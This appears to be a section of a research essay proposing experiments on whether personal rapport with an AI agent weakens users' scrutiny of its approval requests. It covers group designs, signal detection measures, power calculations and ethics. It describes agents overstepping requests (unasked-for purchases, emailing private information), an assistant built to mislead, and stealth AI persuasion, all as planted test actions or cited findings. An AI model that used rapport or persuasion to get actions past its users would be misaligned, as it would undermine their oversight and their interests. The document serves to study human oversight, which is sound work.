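*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants asked a language model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the model used what the participant had said earlier or written in a questionnaire, while another had no information about them. Afterward, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended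 on submitting plausible uses.

Participants did not accept more impossible suggestions from the versions of the model that knew more about them. But they came to feel closer to the model by about the same amount in every group, so there was no comparison group in which closeness hadn't risen. If five days of personal conversation had made everyone less careful, this experiment would not have detected it.

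### Four groups and identical requests

A direct test could randomly assign people to four groups. Half would have a personal conversation with the agent, and half would have an equally long one about something neutral, such as public transport. Within each half, some would see the agent do a series of small errands well and others would see it make mistakes. Everyone would then decide whether to approve the same requests from the agent, including some bad ones. Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence together in a similar way, but they collected ratings and didn't ask participants to approve actions.

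| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Personal or neutral conversation, with the same track record | The effect of the personal conversation |
| Good record or visible mistakes, with the same kind of conversation | The effect of track record |
| The effect of conversation when the agent has done well, compared with its effect when the agent has made mistakes | Whether closeness makes people overlook mistakes they have seen |

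The effect of rapport can also be compared with the effect of the agent's track record. If a good record made people block 20 percentage points fewer bad actions and a personal conversation made them block 2 points fewer, companies would have more reason to worry about complacency than about rapport.

The approval requests must be identical because an agent that knows about Ana's father could propose a more suitable trip, which she would have good reason to approve. To prevent this, everyone could give the agent the same dates, budget and contacts on a form, and the errands could be unrelated to the conversation. But the experiment would then miss cases like Ana's ticket, where the agent acts on something she confided. A follow-up could ask everyone to pretend they have the same sick relative, with some people mentioning the relative on the form and others talking about the relative with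 the agent.

A personal conversation might also affect approvals by putting people in a good mood or tiring them out. To test this, an extra group could talk about their lives with one agent and then review requests from a different one. If they were as lenient as people who reviewed requests from the same agent they had talked to, rapport probably wouldn't be the reason.

### Mistakes that people notice

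The mistakes have to be obvious. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, they learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the assistant persuaded 95 percent of the people it had helped four times in a row, but only 61 percent of those it had misled four times. When participants didn't learn the correct answers, an assistant that had always been right was no more persuasive than one that had always been wrong.

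If the agent books an errand for the wrong day, the screen should show the mistake clearly, and the mistake should come shortly before the approvals. In the laboratory part of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when a flawless task came between the failure and the defect. These figures come from just 18 people, but they suggest that a mistake may put people on guard only briefly.

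Visible mistakes can also make people like an agent less. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants found the assistant that always misled them to be less likable than the others. The groups that see mistakes may therefore feel less rapport even after a personal conversation, so researchers need to measure rapport and trust in all four groups.

### Checking that people feel closer

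Psychologists can build closeness quickly with the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two partners ask and answer increasingly personal questions. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes an experiment in which 322 people had either an emotional conversation or small talk with a person or an AI. All of them thought they were talking to a person. According to the study's title, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), the AI had an advantage only when it was labelled as human. An agent that users know is an AI may therefore need more time to build closeness.

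Friendliness can also make people like an agent less. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), people were less satisfied with an AI representative that chatted about the flu season before starting its task. The experiments checked whether participants had noticed the small talk. A study of rapport would need to ask whether they felt at ease with the agent and understood by it, since people can notice friendliness without enjoying it. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable and had slightly less cognitive trust in them. The study should therefore use a two-sided test, which can also detect people becoming more careful after a friendly conversation.

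People also have feelings about AI before a study begins. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that participants' views of their own AI companions strongly predicted their views of a new chatbot. Asking participants about their existing views of AI at the start would let researchers account for them and measure the effect of the conversation more precisely.

The questions about rapport and trust should come after the errands but before the approvals. Jones and colleagues asked about trust and likability only after the final decision, and Yazan and colleagues also asked about trust then, so people's decisions could have affected their answers. But asking about trust before the approvals could make people more wary. The researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants these questions only at the end and comparing the two halves' approvals.

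Even well-timed ratings wouldn't prove that trust caused the approvals, since people who reported more trust might still have approved the requests out of politeness. The experiment randomly assigns only the conversation and the track record, so it can measure their effects much more reliably than it can show how rapport affects approvals.

### Bad actions of several kinds

The seeded bad actions should include different kinds of mistakes that agents make, such as booking a ticket for a different day than the user requested, adding travel insurance nobody asked for, or emailing a manager something private. For developers, they could include a command that deletes more files than the task requires. Rapport might have little effect on whether users approve the wrong date but a large effect on whether they approve insurance that seems thoughtful.

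People's responses to an agent's bad actions vary widely from one action to another. Among the participants Yan asked to approve or refuse every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 percent allowed a public post about the trip. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people resolved between 8 and 75 percent of the hidden defects, depending on the task. A study with only one bad action might therefore measure people's reactions to that action more than the effect of rapport.

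Each bad action, such as booking a train ticket for the wrong day, should have a matching correct version, such as booking the same ticket for the right day. Each participant would see one version from each pair, chosen at random. If participants blocked the wrong-day tickets more often, the researchers would know that the date caused the difference, rather than the price or the mode of travel.

Some actions aren't clearly bad. A participant might want the insurance, for example. The instructions should therefore give a clear budget and purpose, and a separate group who have never used the agent should judge the actions beforehand. If many of them would welcome an action, it isn't a useful test.

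### What to record

No single record of behavior is enough to measure scrutiny.

| Measure | What it could show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | How willing people are to say yes | Combines good and bad actions |
| Decision time | How long people consider a request | Includes distraction, slow reading and chatting |
| Opening the details | Whether people look for more information | People may look without understanding, or may not need to look |
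| Edits | Whether people engage with the content | Someone can improve an email's tone and miss the private information |
| Standing permissions granted | Whether people give up later checks | A narrow permission may be sensible |
| Bad actions blocked | How well people prevent harm | Someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score |

Time spent on a task is a useful measure of checking, despite its faults. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they resolved it, they also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect after they found it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

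People's confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. In 79 percent of the cases where they left a hidden defect unresolved, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their reports of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. Asking users whether they still check their agent carefully would therefore be a poor substitute for planting bad actions and seeing whether users catch them.

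Standing permissions need a separate test. Near the end of the experiment, the agent could offer to stop asking about purchases under a certain amount, and researchers could record whether people accept and what limit they set. If the offer came earlier, people who accepted would see fewer of the later requests, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

### Separating poor judgment from reluctance to refuse

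If people block fewer bad actions after a personal conversation, they may have become worse at recognizing them, or they may have become less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people find a signal among noise, can separate the two. Call the share of bad actions that people block *H* and the share of good actions that they block *F*. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

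*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. The first result, *d′*, measures discrimination, which is how well people tell bad actions from good ones. It is zero if they block both equally often. The second, *c*, measures reluctance to block, and rises as people block fewer actions of both kinds.

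In an invented example, people who had a neutral conversation block 40 percent of bad actions and 5 percent of good ones. Their *d′* is −0.25 + 1.64, or 1.39, and their *c* is 0.95. People who had a personal conversation block 25 percent of bad actions and 2 percent of good ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.38 and a *c* of 1.36. The second group tells good actions from bad about as well as the first, but needs to be more suspicious of an action before blocking it.

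If 20 of every 1,000 actions were bad, the second group would approve 15 of them, compared with 12 for the first group, but would wrongly refuse only about 20 good actions, compared with 49. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Under the same model, the first group's decisions would be ideal if approving a bad action were about 13 times as bad as refusing a good one, and the second group's would be ideal if it were about seven and a half times as bad.

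The remedy would depend on which number had changed. A screen that explains an action's consequences could help people who have become worse at spotting bad actions. People who notice a problem but don't like to refuse might benefit more from a notice in a separate voice, or from a rule that blocks such actions automatically.

People can also block more of an agent's actions without noticing more problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Human supervision improved the results, mainly because people often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervising the agent made them less aware of the manipulative designs. If a study counted only the harm they prevented, this caution could have looked like good judgment.

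Yan's experiment gives a rough idea of realistic values. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and about 5.9 percent of the required actions, for a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of 0.66. These figures come from pooling all the decisions as if one person had made them. Calculating *d′* separately for each person wouldn't work in a new study, because many people would block none of the few bad actions they saw, and *z*(0) is infinite. It would be better to fit everyone's decisions with one model that allows for differences between people and between actions.

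### How many people it would take

Suppose each participant sees one bad action. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed per group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people in each group who block the action. If rapport reduced blocking from the 13.6 percent that Anthropic found among its paid testers to 8.6 percent, a study would need about 616 people per group. To detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent, it would need about 354.

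A group here means everyone who had the same kind of conversation, whatever track record they saw, so the second study would need 708 people in total. Detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of conversation between reliable and unreliable agents would take about four times as many, because that means comparing two differences. A study of 708 people could therefore measure the effect of rapport, but would probably be too small to show whether rapport makes people overlook mistakes.

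Finding no difference between the groups wouldn't rule out an effect. If 40 percent of each group blocked the action, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 points in either direction. The researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter.

Researchers could recruit fewer people by showing each person several bad actions. If each person saw four, and the correlation between one person's decisions was 0.3, about 168 people per group would be enough to detect the fall from 40 to 30 percent. But someone who catches the first bad action may start looking for others. Spreading the four bad actions among 36 good ones would help, and at the pace of Yan's participants, 40 decisions would take a little over five minutes. The researchers should also analyze the first bad action separately, because it would still be the fairest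 test, since nobody would be expecting it.

If people already block few bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, rapport can't reduce blocking much, which researchers call a floor effect. The change in reluctance that reduces blocking from 40 to 25 percent in the invented example would reduce it from 13.6 to about 6.4 percent. A study would need about 310 people per group to detect a halving from 13.6 percent, compared with about 80 to detect a halving from 40 percent. A similar problem would arise if nearly everyone caught the bad actions. Researchers could use a pilot study to choose actions that about half of people block after a neutral conversation.

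### Real stakes and suspicious participants

People may approve actions differently when the money and the inbox aren't theirs. The researchers could give everyone $20 and deduct $2 for each bad action they approve and 25 cents for each good action they refuse. These amounts would also affect how cautious people are, so they would have to be the same in every group. The researchers might also run the study with both small and large penalties, because Bickmore and Cassell suggested that likability matters most in minor decisions. If so, rapport should have less effect when the penalties are large.

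As in Anthropic's test, researchers running a new study could avoid telling participants what it measures. They could truthfully describe it as a study of planning with an AI agent, then ask participants at the end what they thought it was testing. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly could skew the results, because careful people are more likely to notice the bad actions and guess the purpose. Reporting the results with and without them would be safer.

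### Studying people for months

An hour in a laboratory can create some closeness, but it can't reproduce three months of shared history. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how a longer study could work. They built their own AI assistant, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version subtly argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed it.

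Those eight weeks changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. A short experiment might similarly exaggerate the everyday effect of rapport. But the comparison is imperfect, because basic income rarely came up, and four in ten people assigned to the persuasive version never encountered it. An agent's users see approval prompts whenever it needs permission, so rapport would have many more chances to affect them.

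A long-term study of approvals could use the same kind of platform. Each person would be assigned an agent with a set level of warmth, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and would use it for small, real errands. Every week or two, the researchers would replace the text of one ordinary approval prompt with text describing a bad action that the system would never carry out, as in Anthropic's test. They would need to show each group a similar number of prompts so that habituation didn't affect one group more than another.

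People might also drop out because they dislike their agent, which would leave the cold version with only its most tolerant users. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10 percent of participants after the first session, with no significant difference between groups. A study lasting months could lose more, so researchers should also test people who have stopped using the agent regularly, if they agree to come back.

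### Consent and debriefing

Telling people to expect bad actions would ruin the test, but the researchers don't have to hide everything. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception, and promised a full explanation afterward. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Researchers studying approvals could tell participants that some details would be explained only at the end, and that no request could spend their own money or contact anyone they know. Limiting the requests this way would make the task less realistic, but it would protect people who hadn't agreed to take part, such as a participant's manager.

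The conversations also carry risks. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes screening volunteers for severe distress, monitoring the messages and having a plan for stopping the study. It reports no harm, but after learning the truth, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Participants who knew their agent was an AI would avoid that shock, but they might still feel used if they had talked about a sick parent and then learned that the agent's sympathy was part of a test of their attention.

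In the debriefing, researchers should explain why the agent was friendly and which requests were bad, and mention that many careful people miss them. They should also let participants delete their conversations, as Akbulut and colleagues did. In a long study, they should cancel any standing permissions at the end and warn participants before removing the agent.

Researchers outside universities and companies may have no ethics board to consult. Yan had none, and used a simulation that involved no real accounts. A simulation is probably the best place to start, since it avoids most of the practical risks, but encouraging someone to confide in an agent could still harm them.

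### What companies could learn from their own records

Companies with popular agents have records of millions of approvals. They could use these to check whether people who chat more with their agent decide faster, open fewer details or grant broader permissions. But any difference might arise because those people have simpler errands or a more reliable agent. Salerno and colleagues found that risk, time and fatigue also affect how closely people monitor an agent, and most of these don't appear in a company's records.

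The records also don't label the bad actions. Refunds, complaints and undone changes reveal some of them, but only those that someone noticed. Code is easier to check afterward. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzes real sessions with coding agents, ran an automated scan for security flaws and found them about 3.8 times as often in code written almost entirely by agents as in code written by people alone. The scan doesn't show whether a developer had looked for the flaws. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also points out that reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions are separate decisions, and that little is known about whether people who are careful with one are careful with the other.

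A company could learn much more by randomly assigning users a warmer or cooler version of the same agent. It would first have to test whether both versions make the same mistakes, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. It could then see whether warmth changes approvals, refunds and standing permissions, but it still wouldn't know how many bad actions users missed. To estimate that, it could invite some users to receive occasional fake requests, much as employers send their staff fake phishing emails. Volunteers would probably be more careful than most users, but the company could still compare the warm and cool versions among them.
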